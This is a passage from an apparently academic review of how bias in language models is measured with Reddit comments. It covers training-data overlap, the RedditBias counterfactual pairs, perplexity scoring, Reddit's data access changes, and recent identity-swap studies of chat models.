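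Test sentences from Wikipedia can also overlap with training data. Ono and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia, and one of the models they tested, BERT, was trained on it. OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from WebText because many tests use Wikipedia text, and overlap with the training data would have made the results harder to interpret.

### How many test comments OPT had already processed

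OPT's Reddit data came from an earlier chatbot project. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes 1.5 billion training examples from comments posted through July 2019. The researchers removed comments by known bots, comments from non-English communities, deleted comments, and strings of more than 2,048 characters without a space. When they removed a comment, they also removed all the replies below it.

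Meta then reduced the data further by keeping only the longest chain of comments in each discussion, according to *Dolma* (2024), which introduces the open corpus and reviews the training data of earlier models. This cut the Reddit data by 66%.

Probably less than a third of Husse and Spitz's 2014 comments were in OPT's training data. The share would be about a third if Meta's cut had affected all comments equally, but the cut tended to remove a larger share of large discussions. A discussion with 1,000 comments and a longest chain of 20 lost 98% of them, while one with three comments in a single chain lost none. Large discussions supply many of Reddit's comments, so a comment picked at random is more likely than not to come from a discussion that Meta cut heavily. The filters for bots and deleted comments reduce the overlap a little more.

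Even a much smaller overlap would affect nearly every draw. A CEAT draw for C1 uses 100 comments. If 10% of the comments were in the training data, a draw would contain ten of them on average, and only about one draw in 38,000 would contain none. A tester would therefore have to remove those comments before drawing, because discarding the affected draws would leave almost none.

*Dolma* also notes that Meta doesn't say in its description of OPT whether anyone removed test material from the training data. Doing so would hardly have helped with CEAT, because developers usually look for known benchmarks with fixed questions. CEAT's sentences are ordinary comments that a tester may not select until years later.

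### What prior exposure can do to a probability score

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the words in its training text more probable. If that text included a comment, especially many times, the model may give the comment's exact words a higher probability than it otherwise would. Probability-based tests measure this probability directly.

In the earlier example of Kurita and colleagues' score, mentioning a programmer raised the probability of *he* from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowered that of *she* from 0.10 to 0.05, which gave a score of about 1.1.

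Suppose the sentence is a comment from the training data in which the writer used *he*, and that this exposure doubles the probability of *he* and halves that of *she*. There are two possibilities:

- If the rest of the comment is enough to trigger the effect, all four probabilities change, to 0.60 and 0.40 for *he* and 0.025 and 0.05 for *she*. The ratios are still 1.5 and 0.5, so the score stays at 1.1.
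- If the effect occurs only when *programmer* is present, the ratios become 3 and 0.25. The score rises to the logarithm of 12, about 2.5.

Kurita and colleagues' correction can therefore remove all of the effect or none. If the commenter had written *she* instead, the score in the second case would be about −0.3. It would then depend more on what one commenter wrote than on what the model generally associates with programmers.

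Husse and Spitz ran this method only on BERT, so their probability scores don't have this problem. It would arise if someone adapted the method to a model trained on Reddit. Comments edited to mention another group add a complication, because the model may have been trained on the original but not the edited version.

### What it can do to an embedding score

Exposure affects cosine-based tests less directly, because they don't use the model's word probabilities. But the vectors they compare are connected to those probabilities, particularly in models like GPT-2 and OPT, which predict each word from the top-layer vector of the word before it. CEAT uses the top-layer vector of the test word. If training has made a particular word more probable after *John* in a particular comment, the vector CEAT uses for *John* reflects that.

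Training on the comments is unlikely to have had strong effects in Husse and Spitz's experiment, because OPT can use only the four or so words before the test word, and those words rarely identify a comment. During training, OPT also processed comments as part of a discussion, but the test omits the surrounding discussion.

The model is also small. It is the smallest version of OPT, with 125 million parameters, and *Dolma* gives the size of its training data as 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is 1,440 tokens per parameter, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny part of the text word for word. The most likely exceptions are jokes and slogans that users copy many times. Larger models can store more, so the risk is greater for them.

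Exposure also has to affect the two groups differently to change the gap between them. Let q be the share of test comments that were in the training data, and e the average change in a group's association score in those comments. Then:

change in gap = q₁ × e₁ − q₂ × e₂

If a third of each group's comments were in the training data and exposure raised those comments' scores by 0.02 in both groups, the gap between the groups wouldn't change. If exposure instead raised them by 0.02 in one group and lowered them by 0.02 in the other, the gap would grow by about 0.013, which would add about 0.2 to d with a spread of 0.06. This could happen if exposure makes the model's vectors reflect each comment's content more strongly and the two groups appear in different kinds of comments.

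### Learning from the same comments or from similar ones

A model can learn a bias from Reddit without having been trained on any of the test comments. If its training text includes many comments that link men with work, it may learn that general association. Wald and Pfahler's experiment supports this, since copies of one model developed different biases after training on different communities. A test should detect associations learned this way because they are part of the model's real bias, whereas recall of particular test sentences is a source of measurement error.

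Ungless and colleagues took some care to separate their retraining data from their test data. They used comments from different years for each, left every name in the CEAT tests out of the retraining data, and removed *intelligent* from one of the test's word lists because they had used it in training. They report that the retraining largely succeeded in reducing the CEAT scores. The improvement must therefore have extended to names the retraining didn't target. But they designed the retraining to remove associations, so the result doesn't show how ordinary exposure to Reddit affects a model.

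Husse and Spitz's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prior exposure to Reddit either. Switching from templates to Reddit comments lowered OPT's average CEAT score by a smaller proportion than BERT's or GPT-2's. OPT's training on Reddit might explain the difference, but the models differ in many other ways, and ELMo, which was trained on news, scored higher on Reddit comments than on templates. Husse and Spitz say they didn't consider how developers had selected the training data. Schuster and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of prior exposure because they varied the type of context instead.

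Meta kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit discussion in OPT's training data, so a tester could check whether training on the comments affects bias scores. Comments inside and outside the longest chain of a 2014 discussion concern the same topic, come from the same community and date from the same days, but OPT was trained only on those inside it. The tester could run CEAT separately on each set and compare the scores. Long chains tend to be arguments between a few people, so the tester would need to match comments by their depth in the discussion. BERT could serve as a control because it was trained on neither set. If it showed the same difference between them, exposure couldn't be the cause.

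### Reddit's licences and the closing of its archive

Reddit now sells access to its text. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that Google signed an expanded agreement in 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and that OpenAI signed a similar one later that year. Reddit has also sued Anthropic, accusing it of scraping users' comments to train Claude.

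In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $48 million from sources other than advertising, including licensing, up 35% from a year earlier. The site held more than 27 billion posts and comments, over 50 times the 500 million comments that Guo and Caliskan sampled from. Anyone testing a commercial model from a company that has licensed Reddit's text should assume that the model's training data may include old public comments.

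Independent researchers, meanwhile, have lost access. In 2023, Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API, which programs use to download posts and comments. It also cut off Pushshift, which has since served only approved moderators. Researchers still share the older files.

*Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the remaining free access is ending too. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public access after 31 October 2026. On 12 January 2027, it will start removing access for apps and users that haven't registered or responded to it, and in March it will close public access completely. Research tools will have to move to Reddit's developer platform or operate under a commercial agreement. As recently as August 2026, Reddit had said it would continue to support limited public access.

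Reddit is also making the site harder to read without an account. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told Fischer that this would improve the site, help the advertising business and keep bots from scraping data. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) finds only two of these reasons believable and suspects that the company mainly wants more money for its shareholders. Old comments are now the easiest for a tester to obtain, and newer models are most likely to have learned from them.

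### Using comments from after the training cutoff

The simplest way to avoid overlap is to use comments that people posted after the developer finished collecting training data. Husse and Spitz recommend that future tests use text from outside the models' training data, though they don't say how to get it. The tester needs to know the cutoff date, and some developers add newer text in later stages of training. A new comment can also quote an older one, so a recent date doesn't guarantee that the model wasn't trained on the text.

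Testers who use only comments written after a model's training data ends may need new comments for each new model. A model whose data ends in 2024 was not trained on comments from 2025, but its successor may have been. If the tester replaces the comments each time, a difference between two models' scores may come from the comments instead of the models.

Running the older model on the new comments would separate the effect of changing the comments from the effect of changing the model. Suppose an older model scored 0.40 on comments from 2023 and a newer model scores 0.28 on comments from 2026, so the newer model appears less biased. If the older model scores 0.30 on the 2026 comments, then 0.10 of the difference comes from the change in comments and only 0.02 from the change in model. This check doubles the number of runs and requires the tester to keep a copy of the older model.

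Recent comments may also have been written by AI. In 2025, the moderators of the community changemyview disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there over several months. Some of the accounts posed as members of particular groups, including one that claimed to be a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Such comments are a serious problem for a bias test because a model invented both the speaker and the opinion.

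The effect on the average association depends on how common such comments are. If a share r of the comments are AI-written, then:

gap in the sample = (1 − r) × gap in human comments + r × gap in AI-written comments

Suppose the gap is 0.05 in human comments and zero in AI-written ones, because the models that wrote them avoid stereotypes. If 20% of the comments are AI-written, the gap in the sample falls to 0.04. The tester might conclude that Reddit users or the tested model had become less biased, when neither had changed. AI-written comments that repeat stereotypes would have the opposite effect.

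Detection software makes mistakes, especially with short texts, so filtering would leave in some AI-written comments and remove some human ones. If it wrongly removed comments in formal or non-native English more often than others, the sample would also underrepresent people who write that way. Comments from 2014 don't need filtering, because no chatbot of that time could write convincing comments at scale. Testers often have to choose between old comments, which are almost certainly human but may have been in the model's training data, and comments too recent to have been in it, which may be AI-written.

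### Private text and searchable training data

Text that was never public avoids part of this problem. A company could test a model on its own customer messages or internal discussions, and a researcher could pay people to write comments. Embedding tests run on downloaded models, so the text can stay on the tester's computer and out of future training data.

Other researchers can't check a result that comes from private text, and much of what is known about CEAT's weaknesses comes from researchers who repeated the test or compared published scores. An independent team could at best repeat the procedure on different sentences. There may also be too little private text. C6 with 1,000 comments per word needs 32,000 comments that contain the right names and attribute words, and a company's messages may not mention people called Joan or Greg often enough. Newer Reddit comments would provide more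 text, but the tester would have to buy them, and the licence might not allow the tester to publish the sample. Other buyers could also train models on the same comments.

Testers can keep the old comments if the model's training data is open. With a model like OLMo, they can search the training corpus for each comment in the sample and separate the ones that appear in it from the rest. Comparing the model's scores on the two groups would show directly whether exposure changes the score.

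This remedy works only for the few models whose developers publish their training data. A search can also miss a comment if the developers changed its punctuation or removed a user's name. Searching for a nine-word fragment like those CEAT uses may instead match several unrelated comments, particularly if the fragment consists of common words. The tester should therefore search for the whole comment first, then for long parts of it, and only then run CEAT on the shortened version.

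## Comments edited to mention another group

Comments about one group differ from comments about another. A tester can remove most of that difference by taking a real comment, changing only the group it mentions, and comparing the model's responses to the two versions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair with the same topic and tone, so the context difference c in the earlier formula is close to zero.

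In *RedditBias* (2021), Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues paired Reddit comments with copies edited to mention another group, covering five types of bias. They used the pairs to test DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft researchers had trained on Reddit conversations.

### From a stereotype to a pair of phrases

For each type of bias, Barikeri and colleagues followed the same steps:

1. List names for a minority group and negative stereotypes about it, based on sociological literature.
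2. Search Reddit for comments that contain both a group name and a stereotype, such as "Jews are" and *greedy*.
3. Keep the comments with fewer than 150 characters.
4. Cut out a phrase with up to seven tokens on either side of the group name.
5. Have people label the comment and the phrase separately as biased or not.
6. Replace the group name in each biased phrase with the name of a dominant group.

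In their example, "everyone knows jews are greedy" becomes "everyone knows christians are greedy".

Three annotators divided the comments, so only one person labelled each. As a check, a fourth person relabelled 100 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for comments and 0.67 for phrases. By a common rule of thumb, 0.67 is about the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

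| Groups (minority / dominant) | Comments labelled | Biased comments | Biased phrases | Phrases used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews / Christians | 2,112 | 1,099 | 1,196 | 238 |
| Muslims / Christians | 1,802 | 1,159 | 1,191 | 236 |
| Black / white people | 3,000 | 2,620 | 1,270 | 254 |
| women / men | 2,976 | 2,081 | 2,026 | 253 |
| LGBTQ / straight people | 1,983 | 1,119 | 1,189 | 235 |

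Three of the five types have more biased phrases than biased comments, probably because some phrases express a bias only when they stand alone. The writer of "he just thinks all blacks are criminals" is reporting someone else's view, but a phrase taken from the sentence could leave out "he just thinks". The test uses the phrases, so some of its hostile sentences come from people who were objecting to such views.

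### Perplexity and the t-test

Barikeri and colleagues compared the two versions of each phrase by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives the n words of a phrase the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 100 means the words are, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 100 equally likely words. If the original phrases have lower perplexity than the edited ones, the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability when it concerns the minority group.

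The researchers removed pairs in which either perplexity was more than three standard deviations from the mean, then ran a t-test on the rest. For N matched pairs, with s the standard deviation of the differences, the usual formula is:

t = mean of (original perplexity − edited perplexity) ÷ (s ÷ √N)

A negative t points to a stereotypical bias, and the result counts as significant if p is below 0.05. With 236 pairs, a mean difference of only about 0.13 standard deviations is enough to reach significance. Like CEAT's p-value, t depends on the sample size, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias.

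### What DialoGPT's results were, and what debiasing changed

DialoGPT was significantly biased against Jews and against Muslims. The differences for gender, race and sexual orientation were not significant. The gender difference was in the stereotypical direction, and the other two were slightly in the opposite direction.

Barikeri and colleagues then retrained the model with each of four debiasing methods:

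- The first penalises differences between the probabilities of paired words such as *muslim* and *christian*. It made the bias against Muslims insignificant, but not the bias against Jews.
- The second makes the vectors of paired words equally similar to the vector of a stereotype word. It worked for the bias against Jews only.
- Hard debiasing removes from the stereotype words' vectors the component that separates the two groups. It worked for both.
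- Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on the biased phrases together with their edited versions. It also worked for both.

On the three types where the model had no significant bias at the start, all four methods tended to overcorrect. The model began to link negative stereotypes with the dominant group, such as *criminal* with *caucasian*, and a few of these new biases were significant.

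The researchers recommend hard debiasing and counterfactual augmentation because both methods preserved the model's conversational abilities. However, in their own test of whether the model could keep track of what a user had asked for, hard debiasing for the bias against Muslims lowered the score from 0.944 to 0.881, where 1 is perfect. Counterfactual augmentation never lowered this score.

Counterfactual augmentation has an advantage on this test because it trains the model on phrases that use the same replacement words as the test phrases. The edited test phrases may therefore become more probable simply because the model has learned those words in that kind of sentence.

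### Hostile comments and awkward replacements

Barikeri and colleagues searched for stereotypes, so they found hostile comments by design. Annotators labelled 87% of the comments about Black people as biased, but the search had selected only comments with a phrase like "Black people are" and a word like *violent*. This figure doesn't measure how often Reddit users write such things, or how a model treats the many ordinary comments about the same group. CEAT's random samples represent ordinary use better.

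Replacing a name can also change more than the group. One comment in the collection claims that all terrorists are Arabs, and the replacement list changes *arabs* to *americans*. Both versions are false, but only the original resembles a common slogan. A model could assign the original a higher probability because it has learned the slogan, which is arguably a bias, or because the edited sentence makes little sense in any context. Other comments cite crime statistics about Black people, and replacing the group with white people while keeping the numbers makes a different factual claim.

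Some replacements are rare or ungrammatical. *Bisexuals* becomes *monosexuals*, a word few people use, and *gays* becomes *straight*, which turns "gays are" into "straight are". The gender list changes *she* to *he* but has no entry for *her*, so replacing only the listed words would turn "my wife is a nurse and loves her job" into "my husband is a nurse and loves her job".

Rare words distort the score because perplexity includes the probability of the group's name. Suppose a model gives the words of "many bisexuals are indecisive" probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.5 and 0.002. Their product is 10⁻⁸, so the perplexity is 100. If *monosexuals* is a hundred times less probable than *bisexuals* and nothing else changes, the perplexity rises to 316. The phrase then counts as evidence of bias, even though *indecisive* is equally probable after both names. A common replacement such as *straight*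 can lower the perplexity and hide a bias. Kurita and colleagues' score avoids most of this problem because it corrects for how probable each group word is without the attribute.

### Originals the model may have learned from

Training-data overlap is a particular problem for edited comments because it can affect the original without affecting the edited version. If DialoGPT was trained on the original comment, the original may have a lower perplexity than the edited version for that reason alone. In RedditBias, the original always mentions the minority group, so this effect would always look like stereotypical bias.

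In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained models on 147 million exchanges from Reddit discussions between 2005 and 2017. They turned every path from the start of a discussion to a final reply into a training example, so an early comment with many replies could appear in many examples. They trained the small model, the size Barikeri and colleagues tested, on up to five passes through the data. Barikeri and colleagues searched 3.33 years of comments but don't give the dates, so the size of the overlap with the training data is unknown.

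Privacy researchers use nearly the same comparison to detect training data. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, trained GPT-2 further on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. They then made 100 copies of a text, each with one word replaced by a plausible alternative, and computed:

score = loss on the original − average loss on the edited copies

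Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a strongly negative score suggests that the original text was in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new texts, this test correctly flagged 8.3% of the news summaries, 7.4% of the tweets and 2.3% of the Wikipedia excerpts from the training data.

These rates are too low to identify most individual training texts, but an average over many pairs can reveal a much smaller effect. If the scores followed normal curves with equal spread, the rates would correspond to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations for tweets and 0.3 for Wikipedia. In RedditBias, a shift of 0.13 is enough for significance. The two standard deviations measure different things, though. Mattern and colleagues also trained on at most 150,000 texts, and a single comment among 147 million exchanges probably affects the scores much less.

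DialoGPT's results fit both explanations, although some look like evidence against exposure as the main cause. Exposure should lower the perplexity of the original comments for all five types of bias, but for race and sexual orientation the edited phrases were slightly more probable. Barikeri and colleagues think this is because Zhang and colleagues had filtered out offensive replies and many communities likely to contain offensive content, and bias of these two types is often openly offensive. But the filter would also have removed the original comments, so they would have had no advantage from exposure.

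A tester could separate them by starting with comments about both groups. Let b be the model's real preference for the minority version of a sentence, measured in log probability, and e the advantage of any original over its edited copy. The average difference between the minority and majority versions is then:

comments originally about the minority group: b + e

comments originally about the majority group: b − e

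If the two averages were 0.5 and −0.1, b would be 0.2 and e would be 0.3, so most of the first result would come from the editing. Editing in both directions also removes the penalty for awkward replacements, provided they are equally awkward each way. It requires comparable comments about both groups, which may be hard to find for stereotypes that people rarely apply to the majority.

### Two scores for the same stereotypes

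Even with good pairs, the result may depend on how the tester scores them. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared two kinds of score using the same anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes. They used short template sentences containing stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey.

The token-probability score compares a sentence about an LGBTQ+ group with the same sentence about a majority group. It adds up the log probabilities of the words the two sentences share, which leaves out the probability of the group's name. The inference score uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the researchers compare the model's probability that "James is a danger to children" follows from "James is queer" with the probability that it follows from "James is heterosexual". Both scores give the percentage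 of cases that favour the stereotype, so the ideal score is 50.

They tested nine versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each before and after being trained further on news or tweets to try to reduce bias. The table shows four examples.

| Model | Further training on | Token probability, before / after | Inference, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, uncased | news | 74.5 / 45.7 | 62.5 / 51.3 |
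| BERT large, cased | news | 70.7 / 58.5 | 63.2 / 79.5 |
| RoBERTa base | tweets | 69.2 / 54.3 | 73.5 / 77.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | tweets | 55.8 / 38.7 | 59.9 / 72.4 |

In the last three rows, the training appears to reduce bias according to one score and increase it according to the other. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the inference results into a percentage. Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, none of the eight had an R² above 0.328 with token probability, so one score explained at most a third of the variation in the other. The inference scores were often not closely correlated with each other either, since only 5 of their 28 pairings had an R² above 0.5. Some of this inconsistency may be noise from the extra training that the inference task requires, which the researchers ran only once per model.

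Both kinds of score also depended on the wording of the counter-stereotypical sentence, such as whether it said *straight* or *heterosexual*, or *cis* or *cisgender*. Felkner and colleagues say in their abstract that the inference scores are more sensitive to this wording, but in their detailed analysis they say token probability is, although *straight* had about the same influence on both. RedditBias uses a token-probability score and many of the same replacement words, so its results for DialoGPT might well change with another score or another word for the majority group.

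### Chat models that judge edited posts

A tester can compare a chat model's answers to both versions of a post without using probabilities, so the method works on commercial models that return only text. Unlike an embedding test, it can measure whether changing the group changes a decision.

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts from AmItheAsshole, a community where people describe a conflict and others decide whether the poster was at fault. They chose posts that involved one other person, stated both people's genders, and had at least 70% agreement among the human judges. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other person. Four models then gave a verdict on every version.

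The table shows how often swapping one person's gender changed the verdict, and how many of those verdict changes favoured women. The last two columns show how the odds of blaming the poster change when a man is changed to a woman.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Changes favouring women | Odds of blame, female poster | Odds of blame, female other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
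| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

All four models were more lenient towards female posters, but the other person's gender mattered more. In one post, the poster refuses to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models cleared the poster when he and his partner were both men, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman. A test like C6 couldn't reveal this pattern, because it has no roles for the person a model judges and the person affected.

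For most posts, the effect is smaller than the odds ratios suggest. If the odds of blame are 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by nine still leaves the probability below 1%. Across all comparisons, changes favoured women more often than men, by 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

This difference is also more reliable than the total number of changes. A model may give different verdicts on the same text, which adds to the total, but these random changes should favour men and women about equally. When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of posts five times, Qwen's verdicts matched the majority verdict 92% to 94% of the time. At 92%, two runs on identical text could differ about 15% of the time, so many of Qwen's changes probably had nothing to do with gender.

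In the university example, making the partner a woman also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romance. The effect of the other person being female was smaller but still significant in all four models, multiplying the odds by about 2.1 to 4.2.

The rewriting introduces some error. In an audit of 50 rewritten posts, the text showed the other person's intended gender in every post but the poster's in only 92%. Posters call themselves *I*, so a reader may have only one or two clues to their gender, while *he* or *she* marks the other person's gender throughout. This could explain part of the difference between the two effects, though probably not all of it.

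Prior exposure is a smaller concern here than in RedditBias. The models may have been trained on some of the original posts, but GPT-4o produced all four versions of each one, and the original gender combination varies from post to post.

### Adding a sentence instead of replacing a word

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, added a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm straight" to the start of each post and left the rest unchanged. They used 654 posts by people with suicidal thoughts and 153 by people in less acute distress, all from the support community SuicideWatch, and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. They excluded posts that already mentioned an identity. Each post appeared in 16 versions, one with no added sentence and the others each naming one of nine marginalised identities, four majority identities, *student* or *teacher*.

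This design largely solves the exposure problem, because the "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" versions are both edits of the same original. It also avoids awkward replacements.

Six models answered every version. The added identity hardly affected how often they recognised a suicide risk or offered a crisis resource. These rates differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. But some models explained the distress differently. On the posts by people with suicidal thoughts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 4.6% of answers for marginalised identities and 0.5% for majority ones, although the posts made no such connection. Its rate for immigrants was 14%. Qwen3.5-9B's rates were 4.8% for marginalised identities and 0.5% for majority ones. One model's mention of "financial worries" became "your immigration status" when the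 writer was an immigrant.

GPT-5-nano classified the answers. One of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and disagreed with one. Instructions written with a clinician reduced the attributions to 0.3%, so the result depends on both the model and its instructions.

People usually mention something about themselves because they think it matters, so a model might reasonably treat an opening sentence as a clue to the problem. *Student* and *teacher* partly control for this, and models attributed the distress to those roles in at most 1.4% of answers. The control is imperfect because being an immigrant is a more plausible source of hardship than being a teacher. Goel and colleagues object that a plausible cause for a group isn't evidence about one person.

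### Different clues to the same identity

A model may respond differently to the same person depending on how the prompt indicates their identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice rather than Reddit posts. They indicated race through a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed three models' answers.

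The changes for Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of clue was the same, but the correlation for the same group across different types of clue was only 0.66. The type of clue therefore affected the answers more than the race it indicated did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some clues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Goel and colleagues' results for "I'm Black" may therefore not apply to a writer whose name or dialect suggests that they are Black.

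### Comparing models with human readers

People may also respond differently to the two versions of a post. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave the same medical cases to four models and 36 medical students. The cases included 50 posts from AskaDocs, a Reddit community for medical questions, and 50 questions from cancer patients. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to swap or remove the patient's gender, and excluded conditions specific to one sex. Models and students decided whether the patient should manage at home, see a doctor or receive further resources such as tests.

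Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes in gender and writing style affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the edited version. But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, and the models' answers varied little, since they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources.

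A model that answers *yes* in 98% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of about 0.10. A person who answers *yes* half the time and changes 10% of the answers in each direction scores about 0.37, and so looks more stable than the model. Comparing the share of answers that changed would be fairer. Repeated answers to the unedited posts would show how many changes occur by chance.
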